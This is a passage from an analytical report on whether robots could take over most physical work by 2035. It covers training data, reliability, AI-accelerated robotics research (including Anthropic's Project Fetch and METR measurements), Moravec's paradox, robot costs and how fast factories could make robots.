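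*Motus2* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. Its developers tested a robot on five tasks that need skilled fingers, with 20 attempts at each. The robot failed every time without pretraining on human video, but succeeded in an average of 51 percent of attempts with it. A further stage of training on robot data raised the average to 84 percent. The robot screwed in a light bulb in 18 of 20 attempts but put down a phone in only 12. The amount of video probably does not explain why the two studies disagree, since Yuan and colleagues started from about 18,000 hours of raw recordings and the *Motus2* team used up to 20,000 in its scaling tests. But Yuan and colleagues measured errors in predicted movements, while the *Motus2* team counted finished tasks after further training on the robot. A light bulb is in plain view, so the result does not settle the argument about work done by feel.

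### The last few percent of failures

Robots that can do a task most of the time still have to become reliable. Early improvements are fairly easy, because common mistakes recur in the data and one correction can prevent many of them. The remaining failures have many rare causes, such as a torn box, a wet label or two shirts stuck together. If one of these occurs once in 10,000 jobs, a robot has to do about 500,000 jobs to encounter it 50 times. At 600 jobs a day, that takes one robot more than two years, but a hundred robots that share their data need just over a week. Reliability should therefore come much sooner in parcel sorting, where one company can run large fleets, than in trades where every job is different.

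Training a robot to copy people is a poor way to remove its last failures. Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so the robot has seen few examples of how to recover after it knocks something over. A small mistake can also put it in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake.

In reinforcement learning, the robot practises the task, and a person or a program records whether each attempt succeeded. Training then makes the actions that led to better results more likely and the others less likely. The robot therefore learns from its own mistakes, and it can become faster than the people who taught it.

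Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence roughly halved their robots' failures on some hard tasks this way. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley let people correct a robot while it practised. The robot reached near-perfect success on most tasks, including inserting computer parts, after one to two and a half hours of practice on each. It succeeded twice as often on average as it did with imitation, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

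The biggest recent improvement is in Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026. The model adapted to each task with about an hour of robot data after pretraining on half a million hours of human activity.

| Task | Success without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

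On average, failures fell from 36 percent to 1 percent in five months, the equivalent of halving every month. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier models took 34. Reinforcement learning was one of several changes, along with more data and better pretraining, and Generalist did not measure how much it contributed.

The long runs are the best evidence that these numbers are real. The robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help, which would normally be strong evidence for a success rate above 99.8 percent. Folding 86 T-shirts in a row only supports a rate above about 96.6 percent. Both calculations assume that the company did not pick its best run from many.

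Sceptics can object that practice makes a robot reliable at only one task in one place. Practice also requires a clear measure of success, a way to reset the scene, and failures that do no harm. A robot cannot learn to lift patients by trial and error, as it can with boxes, because dropping a patient could injure them. Generalist itself says that some of the tasks it tried did not reach a 99 percent success rate, and that others would need still higher rates or speeds to be useful.

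The best reply is that robots now need little data to learn each task. A language model classed about 7,300 O\*NET tasks as impossible without a body. An hour of robot data for each would come to less than 2 percent of the hours used to pretrain GEN-1. Even a hundred versions of every task, to cover different tools and buildings, would take about 730,000 hours, less than Dyna's collection of human video. Companies could collect enough data if every task were as easy to learn as folding boxes. Nobody knows what share of tasks are that easy, because companies choose which tasks to try and publish mainly the ones that work.

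The required pace of improvement is not extreme. Suppose a robot finishes 90 percent of its jobs in an unfamiliar workplace and needs to finish 99.5 percent to match a worker. Its failure rate would have to halve between four and five times, or about once every two years until the end of 2035. Developers have reduced failures much faster than that on single tasks, but they have not yet shown that they can do it across hundreds of tasks at once, in places they did not choose.

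### What to look for by the end of 2028

On the ordinary-workplace reading, the data dispute is mostly about the half of physical work that robots can now do only in settings built for them. If varied training data let robots cope with unfamiliar rooms and objects, they could do much of this work in ordinary workplaces, and their share of physical work could rise from at most 24 percent towards 74 percent. Results from 2026 support the optimists, though more strongly for short tasks than for whole jobs.

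The dispute over robot hands is about whether robots can reach 80 percent of physical work. Robots cannot yet do 26 percent of physical work in any setting, in large part because they lack dexterity. If work that depends on fine touch fills more than a fifth of physical hours, and Brooks is right about how long robots will take to master it, they will miss the threshold however much video they learn from. For repair and personal care, the evidence still favors Brooks's side.

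Reliability affects every task, including those that robots appear to have learned already. If it improves slowly, many of these tasks will not get past impressive trials with a helper nearby, and such trials do not count under this interpretation of the question.

| Dispute | Result that would favour faster progress | Result that would favour slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | With ten million hours of video, DYNA-2's successor scores well above the 64% that the trend implies on the same 14 tasks, and robots finish most new tasks after a day's practice in an unfamiliar workplace | The score stays on or below the trend, and robots still fail most new tasks after practice |
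| Hands and touch | A robot connects hidden cables and replaces parts in several makes of machine at a useful speed | Skilled people operating the best robot hands remotely still cannot do this work |
| Reliability | Robots in several trades work for 20 days in each of ten unfamiliar workplaces, with human help below 5% of the labour they replace | Robots still need more help than that after months in the same workplace |

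## Whether more capable AI would speed up robotics

Human engineers have done nearly all the work behind past progress in robotics, and their number is limited. If AI systems could take over most of that work, robots might improve much faster than the past rate of 2 percent a year. Even a modest speed-up would take robots past 80 percent by 2035 on the purpose-built reading, but on the ordinary-workplace reading they would have to improve about seven times as fast as before to get there.

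### Four ways AI could help

The argument concerns an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, including scientific research. Its owners could run thousands of copies day and night and assign some of them to robotics. Those copies could:

- write control software and run the experiments that train robot foundation models
- improve simulators, so that robots can practise handling objects without real hardware
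- design better hands, motors and sensors, and workplaces that need less dexterity
- steer robots themselves, by watching through the cameras and choosing what to do next

Better robot software, hardware and simulators would each make the others more useful. Companies have little reason to build a strong, durable robot body while no software can use it, so better software should lead to better hardware. A simulator that modeled contact and friction accurately would supply much of the training data that robots lack. Building one is mostly programming and physics, which AI systems already do well.

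The most direct way for more capable AI to speed up robotics is to control the robots itself. People operating robots remotely can already do much more than the same robots do alone, so an AI with equal abilities could do more with existing robots. But a large model reacts too slowly to tighten the grip on a slipping plate, so some current designs pair a large model, which decides what to do, with a small, fast one that moves the joints. An advanced AI would have to train the fast model for each kind of robot, using data on how that robot's motors and fingers respond.

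### The labour in a self-expanding economy

The July 2026 essay on an AI industrial explosion argues that an AI able to do all remote work could learn to operate most machines. It also estimates how much labour would then remain in an economy devoted to making the robots, chips, power plants and roads it needs to grow. The author started with US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaced the human labour with equivalent chips and robots. The author then divided the occupations this economy needs into O\*NET activities, weighted each activity by the number of people who do it, and sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them.

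| Kind of work | Share of labour | How AI would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded, or possible remotely | over half | Software alone |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with AI at the controls |
| Perception, such as reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone where somebody now walks around |
| Manual work | 33% | Robots that move and handle things |

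About half of the manual work is in factories, where the author expects the least trouble. Industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than people, but planning and installing one costs several times as much as the arm itself. This expense pays off only when the same job repeats thousands of times with little variation. An AI that did the planning and detected errors could use the same arms for much more varied work.

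Outdoor field work makes up another 32 percent of the manual work. The author thinks robots could do most of it because it is coarse and heavy, but acknowledges not grading the construction tasks individually. Maintenance and repair, the remaining 18 percent, is the hardest part because every breakdown is different and the faulty part is often in a cramped space. The author proposes redesigning equipment so that a robot can pull out a whole module and take it to a bench for repair. The author guesses that even a very capable AI using today's robots would fail at a few percent of tasks, mainly work done by feel and the routing of loose cables.

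These figures describe the essay's economy, not physical work in general. That economy makes almost no consumer goods and provides few services, so it doesn't need waiters, babysitters or carers for the elderly. If the hard-to-automate tasks filled 3 percent of its labour, they would be about 6 percent of its physical work. Adding nursing, childcare and hairdressing would raise that share, probably by a lot, given how little nursing robots can do. The author also assumes that products and workplaces can be freely redesigned for robots. The essay is therefore a fairly good argument that advanced AI would take robots past 80 percent on the purpose-built reading, but a much weaker one for ordinary workplaces.

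### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic has tested part of the argument. In August 2025 it randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, against six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks both completed.

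Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed incorrect advice online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team with Claude also made mistakes. It told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. It also trained its software to look for a green ball, which the robot had trouble finding on green artificial grass.

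The Claude model at that time could not do the tasks alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in which a newer model, Opus 4.7, worked without a team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7's times below are averages of three trials.

| | People without Claude | People with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
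|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that all completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for five tasks, including one that only one team completed | not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | no | no | no |

In less than a year, Claude went from failing to connect to the robot to working about 20 times as fast as the better human team. But it still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not correct the robot's movements well enough as the ball rolled off course. People managed to fetch the ball with a handheld controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched it, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current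 models could do the same with more time and supporting software.

The experiment was small and involved no low-level control, such as working out how each leg should move. The human teams were beginners, so an experienced roboticist would have narrowed the gap. The results are good evidence that AI can greatly reduce the time needed to set up an unfamiliar robot, and setup is a large part of the cost of factory automation. They are weak evidence about manual skill, because a beach ball is much easier to handle than a wet plate.

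### What the growth in task lengths measures

AI's progress at computer work is much faster than any progress in robotics. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures it with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

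Applying this trend to robots would be a mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score. None requires a body. The time a person needs is also a poor measure of how hard manual work is for a robot. Turning a sock the right way out takes a person a few seconds but is hard for a robot, while driving across a state takes several hours and may be easier for one.

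METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared AI progress on several kinds of task, including one physical skill, driving. It found that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software and reasoning skills.

Even Tesla's pace might be enough for some robots. If robots' failure rate halved every 20 months, raising their success rate from 90 to 99.5 percent of jobs would take about seven years, or until early 2034. However, Tesla has a large fleet of cars that all practise the same skill, while robots in ordinary workplaces would have to improve at thousands of different tasks.

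METR's trend is more relevant to whether AI can do the research behind better robots. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its coding agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent at launching them. Robotics companies also launch and monitor training runs, so they should benefit too.

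Research that requires judgement is harder for AI. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. A robotics researcher's work is probably even messier, because a failed experiment could be due to the software, a loose cable or a worn gear.

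The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant. But outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

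If AI also doubled the pace of robotics, robots would be able to do only 47 percent of physical work at human level in ordinary workplaces by 2035. Tripling the pace would raise that to 56 percent. Reaching 80 percent would therefore require AI to speed up robotics far more than it has sped up AI research, which needs much less physical testing.

### Moravec's paradox

Sceptics doubt that an AI's skill at research will carry over to handling objects. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine how animals see and move, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are still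 rather bad at it.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) points out that a skill's age explains only part of the pattern. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Skills that meet both conditions should vary little between people, because evolution has already brought nearly everyone close to the same high level, and this is why they seem easy. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate research and software engineering before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

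*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used a language model to score 19,000 O\*NET tasks on this basis. Besides variation in human performance, the scores reflect how much training data exist, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how far the brain's methods are ahead of AI's. Maintenance, farming and construction scored as least exposed. These scores show what the theory predicts but don't test it, because the index assumes that the theory is right.

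The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* says that nobody has tested the paradox empirically. It argues that the paradox mainly reflects which problems AI researchers have chosen to work on, and that it cannot predict which problems will be hard. The researcher surveys give the paradox some support, since AI mastered mathematics earlier than forecast and laundry later than forecast. Running is some evidence against it, because running is also an evolutionarily old skill and robots learned it before they could fold a shirt.

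Even if the paradox holds, it concerns the order in which AI acquires skills, not the time between them. AI might master research first and then use that skill to solve the problem of movement. Part of Erdil's own reasoning suggests this is possible. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain would fill about 100 terabytes, so genes cannot store detailed motor skills. Evolution must instead have produced a good way of learning them within a lifetime, and human or AI researchers might find one too.

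### Where the 92 years come from

A growth model by Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, is much more pessimistic. In the model, people and computers can both do any task, and the total amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is hours of human work, *Q* is the number of calculations that computers spend on the task, and α is the number of calculations needed to replace one hour of human work. Computers can take over the whole task once *Q* reaches α × *L*. In Bara's example, α is 10¹⁴ for mental work and 10²¹ for physical work, so an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computation. There are a billion hours of work to replace each year, and computing power starts at 10²² calculations a year and grows by about 22 percent annually. The waiting time for physical work is then

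ln(10²¹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10²²) ÷ 0.2 = 92.1 years

The forecast wait for mental work is only 11.5 years. The longer wait for physical work depends on a starting value that appears to be in the wrong units. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10²² calculations per second, then uses the same number as the total number of calculations in a year. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting for this reduces the wait for physical work to about six years.

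Other assumptions matter almost as much. A billion hours is the work of only about 500,000 people, while physical work in the United States takes at least 100 billion hours a year. The value of α is also doubtful. Bara cites Erdil's essay for the computing needs of robots, but the essay gives no figure for robots and instead estimates that the whole human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Bara's α works out at nearly 30 times the top of that range. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

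| Assumption changed | Years until computers could do all the physical work |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Starting capacity is 10²² calculations per second | 6 |
| 100 billion hours of work to replace | 29 |
| Computing power doubles every year | 8 |
| An hour of work needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, as in the brain | 3.5 |

None of these numbers is a forecast for robots, because the model leaves out training data, robot hands and testing. Bara also considers a version in which some physical tasks need infinite computation, so people do them forever and keep earning a fixed share of income. But this version assumes machines can never do those tasks, and Bara offers no evidence that such tasks exist, so the model is not a good reason to expect slow progress.

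### Experiments that take real time

A better reason for doubt is that robotics requires physical experiments, which more intelligence does not make much faster. If testing takes half of the time needed to develop a new robot skill, an AI that does everything else ten times as fast will make the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed. For robotics to speed up sevenfold, testing could take no more than a seventh of today's development time, unless the AI also made tests faster or reduced the number needed.

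Robots can do some tests in parallel. A grasp takes only a second or two, so a thousand arms that each try one every ten seconds, 20 hours a day, would make 7.2 million attempts daily. An accurate simulator could add far more. Parallel testing could help a lot with short movements, as long as a person or machine resets the objects. Good researchers also need fewer experiments because they choose more informative ones.

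Wear testing is harder to speed up. If a finger joint has to last 5,000 hours, a full test at 20 hours a day takes 250 days, however many copies run at once. From the start of 2030 to the end of 2035, engineers could fully test at most eight designs one after another. Heavier loads would wear the joints out sooner, but engineers would then have to estimate how long the joints would last in normal use.

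A safety trial with a thousand robots could complete the 300,000 injury-free hours of the earlier example in 15 days, but few employers would let that many unproven robots work among their staff. A major software update could also make a robot's earlier safety record a poor guide to its behaviour, and an AI that kept improving the software would produce such updates often.

Nobody knows how severe these limits are. Anthropic described the need to experiment in the physical world as a major uncertainty in its account of the first robot-dog experiment. It also noted that designing and building new hardware differs from controlling existing hardware.

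### How early the AI would have to arrive

On the purpose-built reading, help from AI could come fairly late and still be enough. If robots kept improving at 2 percent a year until the middle of 2031 and then improved at 4 percent a year, they would reach 80 percent by the end of 2035.

On the ordinary-workplace reading, each year of delay before AI speeds up robotics makes it considerably harder to reach 80 percent by 2035. The table assumes that robots start at 24 percent and improve at the past rate until the speedup begins.

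| Speed-up begins at the end of | Share of the remaining work robots must learn each year | Compared with the past rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 8 times |
| 2029 | 19% | 10 times |
| 2031 | 27% | 13 times |
| 2033 | 45% | 22 times |

If developers needed two years to build better simulators, make new hands and train robots in enough different workplaces, more capable AI that arrived at the end of 2027 would start to increase the share of work robots can do at the end of 2029. To reach 80 percent, robots would then have to learn almost a fifth of the remaining work every year for six years. That seems possible if most of the difficulty is in software, but unlikely if robots also need several generations of new hands.

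An AI that can do all remote work would therefore probably have to arrive before 2030 to give robots a good chance of reaching 80 percent in ordinary workplaces. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some forecasters expect one well before then. If it arrived in 2032 or later, it could still improve the software of robots already in service, which might be enough for warehouse work or cleaning but not for jobs that need robot hands that don't exist yet.

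## Cost and the number of robots that could be built

A robot that can do a job may still cost more than the worker, and even a cheap one may not be available in sufficient numbers. These two limits largely determine the answer on the cost and use readings. On the purpose-built and ordinary-workplace readings, a task counts once a robot passes the test, whatever its price, so the limits matter only indirectly. A small market would slow the robots' learning, because robots in service produce the practice data and injury records that developers need.

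### What an hour of robot work costs

*Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) reports estimates of a robot's hourly cost ranging from $2 to more than $35. The estimates differ mainly in which costs they include. The $2 estimate, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software and scheduled maintenance but not the cost of the robot itself. The highest estimates come from early deployments in which robots were idle much of the time and needed close supervision.

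A full calculation adds up what the employer pays over the robot's life and divides it by the amount of work the robot does in that time:

cost per worker-hour replaced = (price + installation + yearly upkeep × years) ÷ (years × hours per year × relative output) + help × worker's hourly cost

Relative output is the robot's hourly output as a fraction of a worker's. Help is the human time the robot needs as a fraction of the labour it replaces.

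Digit, a humanoid that moves boxes and containers in warehouses and factories, is a good example because its maker, Agility Robotics, had to publish its prices before going public. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) lists about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over Agility's assumed five-year life for the robot, the total is about $400,000, or $80,000 a year. Electricity would add well under a dollar an hour.

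Agility puts the full cost of a worker at $30 an hour. If Digit works as fast as a person, it becomes cheaper than the worker when it runs more than about 2,700 hours a year, which is more than one shift. But Minevich reports a JPMorgan estimate that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. The table does not account for human help.

| Digit's working hours per year | Cost per worker-hour at human speed | At half of human speed | At a third |
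|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $40 | $80 | $120 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| 7,300 (20 hours every day) | $11 | $22 | $33 |

At half of human speed, Digit costs less than a $30-an-hour worker only if it is busy for most of the day and night, and at a third of human speed it never costs less. Human help equal to 5 percent of the labour replaced would add $1.50 to every figure in the table.

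The bottom row also assumes that the robot lasts for five years at 20 hours a day, or 36,500 hours of work. No Digit can have worked that long for a customer. When Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* appeared, the previous model had been at customers' sites for three years, which is only about 26,000 hours even without a break.

Agility's own sales case also depends on how fast its Digit robot works. Khaberni's *أول موظف لا يطلب راتبا ولا إجازة* describes a comparison in which people covering 120 hours a week cost about $200,000 a year and a leased Digit costs about $100,000. If the customer needs two Digits to match the workers' output, the saving disappears. JPMorgan's estimate that customers could save about $100,000 a year with robots that work several shifts probably depends on similar assumptions.

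### The 0.3 percent result

Anthropic compared the yearly cost of robots with workers' pay across the US economy and found that robots were competitive for 0.3 percent of job tasks. Dagens PS reports the 0.3 percent as a share of total working time, which supports the earlier conversion to about 0.7 percent of physical hours.

Hand packing is the main example of work where robots are already cheaper. A robot costs about $45,400 a year and a packer $49,000, according to El Español. The $3,600 difference is about 7 percent of the packer's pay, so a robot that needed more than that share of a packer's time would cost more than the packer, unless Anthropic's figure for the robot already includes human help.

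최 reports that welding by robot costs about five times as much as welding by a person, largely because the employer must also automate the work around the weld. Several machines that each do part of a job are expensive, and the purpose-built reading leaves out their cost.

Small price cuts make little difference. 최 reports that if robots became 20 percent cheaper, they would be competitive for 0.8 percent of all working hours, or about 1.7 percent of physical hours. Anthropic assumes that prices will keep falling by about 3 percent a year, as they have in the past. At that rate, a 20 percent cut would take about seven years, and robots would take 40 years to become competitive for 10 percent of job tasks.

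### How fast costs could fall

Humanoid prices have recently fallen much faster than 3 percent a year. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree dropped 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,400 yuan, according to Hindustan Times. That is a fall of 47 percent a year. Prices fell more slowly over a longer period. According to the same article, a research humanoid that cost about $1 million new in the mid-2000s has an equivalent today at around $50,000. That is a fall of 14 percent a year.

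Forecasters expect slower declines than Unitree's. The research firm IDTechEx expects the average price to fall from about $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030 (Malinga, 2026, *Humanoid robots closer to commercial reality*). Goldman Sachs expects a fall from $41,788 in 2025 to $21,349 in 2035 (El Cronista, *El negocio de u$s 138.000 millones que ya eligió a sus acciones*). The starting prices differ so much that the firms are probably averaging over different mixes of machines.

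A 3 percent annual decline over Anthropic's 40 years reduces a price by 70 percent, so robots become competitive for 10 percent of job tasks once they cost about 30 percent of what they do now. The table shows how long that would take at each of these rates if the entire cost of robot work fell, not only the purchase price, and wages stayed the same.

| Price trend | Fall per year | Years until robots are competitive for 10% of job tasks |
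|---|---|---|
| Past equipment prices, used by Anthropic | 3% | 40 |
| Goldman Sachs forecast, 2025–2035 | 6.5% | 18 |
| Research humanoid, mid-2000s to 2026 | 14% | 8 |
| IDTechEx forecast, 2024–2030 | 17% | 6.5 |
| Unitree's average price, 2023–2025 | 47% | 2 |

The last row is not a realistic forecast for work robots. Unitree's average price fell partly because customers were buying a much smaller and cheaper model that it introduced in 2024. In addition, few of these machines do paid work. Hindustan Times cites an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60 percent of the robots shipped between January and June 2026.

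The purchase price is also only part of a robot's cost, making up half of the $400,000 total for Digit. If it fell by 20 percent a year for nine years and the other costs stayed the same, the total would fall by only 6 percent a year, to about $227,000. Robots become competitive for 10 percent of job tasks when their cost falls to 30 percent of today's level. Cheaper hardware alone could not achieve this for Digit, because the other $200,000 is half of today's total. If installation, upkeep and supervision also became 20 percent cheaper each year, robots would reach the 30 percent level in five and a half years, and a welding robot that now costs five times as much as a human welder would match the welder's cost in late 2033.

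Making robots faster could reduce the cost of their work more than making their parts cheaper. If a robot goes from a third of human speed to human speed, each job costs a third as much, even if the robot's price stays the same. Better software could provide much of that increase in speed. Anthropic's 3 percent figure therefore looks too low for general-purpose robots, although it may be right for mature equipment such as factory arms.

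Even so, robots are far from 80 percent if cost counts. Ten percent of all job tasks is about 22 percent of physical work. Eighty percent of physical work is about 37 percent of all working time, and today's robots can do 34 percent in any setting, so they would miss the threshold even if they were free. To reach it by 2035, robots would have to learn more of the work and become several times cheaper for most of the work they can already do.

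### Obstacles besides price

Installation can cost more than the robot, as it does with factory arms. Digit's $20,000 installation fee is low by comparison, but Digit mostly moves containers between fixed points. Minevich points out that if a robot needs an engineer whenever its surroundings change, deploying it is still an integration project. Small businesses would suffer most, because they have fewer identical jobs to spread the expense over.

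Safety rules make robots more expensive to use near people. The first international safety standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, is still being written. Meanwhile, many employers have to put barriers around their robots, which takes up floor space and rules out work in a crowded kitchen or shop. Agility Robotics says in its own announcement that it designed Digit 5 to work without barriers by detecting people and stopping, moving away or sitting down.

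Trade policy could keep robot prices in the United States above those in China. Shah reports in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* that the US government has found that imported robots and industrial machinery pose a national security risk, and that JPMorgan says this could lead to tariffs. Chinese makers account for much of the recent fall in prices, so a forecast for the United States should not simply adopt their price trend.

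Customers and staff may also object to robots. Laurente-Ticong reports in *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035* that 61 percent of US executives in a Capgemini Research Institute survey expected a lack of social acceptance to be a critical obstacle to humanoids. Only 3 percent of organisations in 16 countries were expanding their use of humanoids across several sites or operations, and another 9 percent reported limited use. The executives were guessing how other people will react, so their answers are weaker evidence than the low rate of use, which itself has several possible causes. Preferences probably matter most in personal care and least in warehouses, where customers don't see the work being done.

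### How fast factories could make robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly manufacturers could increase production if robots became good and cheap enough for employers to want tens of millions of them. They start from robot output in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
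| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

If these trends continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière do not trust that number, because it is easy to double production quickly when starting from a few hundred machines, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, since customers use them for inspection and security.

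They looked at wars to see how a sudden jump in demand could affect output. The numbers below are yearly multipliers, so 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's.

| Product | Before the shock | After it |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
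| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases judged most comparable, the multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. It rose much more for rubber and somewhat less for drones. If the same range applied to robots, output of four-legged machines could double every five to eight months, and output of arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. Actual growth could be slower or faster. Governments at war can order car factories to make tanks, which no robot company can do, but robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would attract far more money than tanks did.

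The first delay is building new factories. A company in China can build one in six to nine months with an unlimited budget, while a new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more. Converting an existing US car plant takes six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the plants and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. These numbers are large but not extraordinary for the car industry.

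The other limit is the supply of parts. Most parts, including cameras, batteries and bearings, are already plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce. A precision reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the number built in 2025.

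Reducer suppliers can expand, since reducers do not need the clean rooms or extreme precision that computer chips do. Current expansion plans would allow roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and a sudden jump in demand might raise that to between 5 and 15 million. Robots with dexterous hands, the ones best suited to repair and care, would be the hardest to make in large numbers because they need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, which would reduce the number of robots that could be built.

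Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario with a huge demand shock at the end of 2027. They consider it clearly achievable for output to reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausible for it to reach 5 to 10 million. They think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Their central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million. They leave out robots that help build other robots and assume ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion, so more capable AI could make these totals too low by 2035.

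### How many robots the threshold requires

On the use reading, robots must do 80 percent of the hours, so the size of the fleet matters. A rough estimate for the United States needs these assumptions:

- About 160 million people work an average of 1,750 hours a year, or 280 billion hours in total.
- Physical tasks take 46 percent of that time, or about 129 billion hours, and unpaid housework does not count.
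- Robots must therefore replace about 103 billion hours of human work.
- The amount and mix of work stay as they are now, and no robots stand idle as spares.

The answer then depends on how much each robot gets done.

| Case | Hours each robot works per year | Output per hour, compared with a worker | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy and fast | 7,000 | 100% | 15 million |
| Two shifts at half speed | 4,000 | 50% | 52 million |
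| One shift at a third of human speed | 2,000 | 33% | 155 million |

The middle case, in which one robot replaces a little more than one full-time worker, is the most reasonable for planning. A robot could work seven thousand hours a year in a large warehouse, but not in a restaurant, a school or a house under construction, where most of the work has to happen at certain times of day.

Fifty-two million robots is about 11 times the number of industrial robots in operation worldwide at the end of 2024. Factories made about 586,000 arms and humanoids in 2025. If each lasted five years, that output could sustain a fleet of at most about three million. A fleet of 52 million would need more than ten million new robots a year to replace the ones that wear out. Driverless vehicles and other specialised machines would do some of the work, so not all of these robots need to be humanoids.

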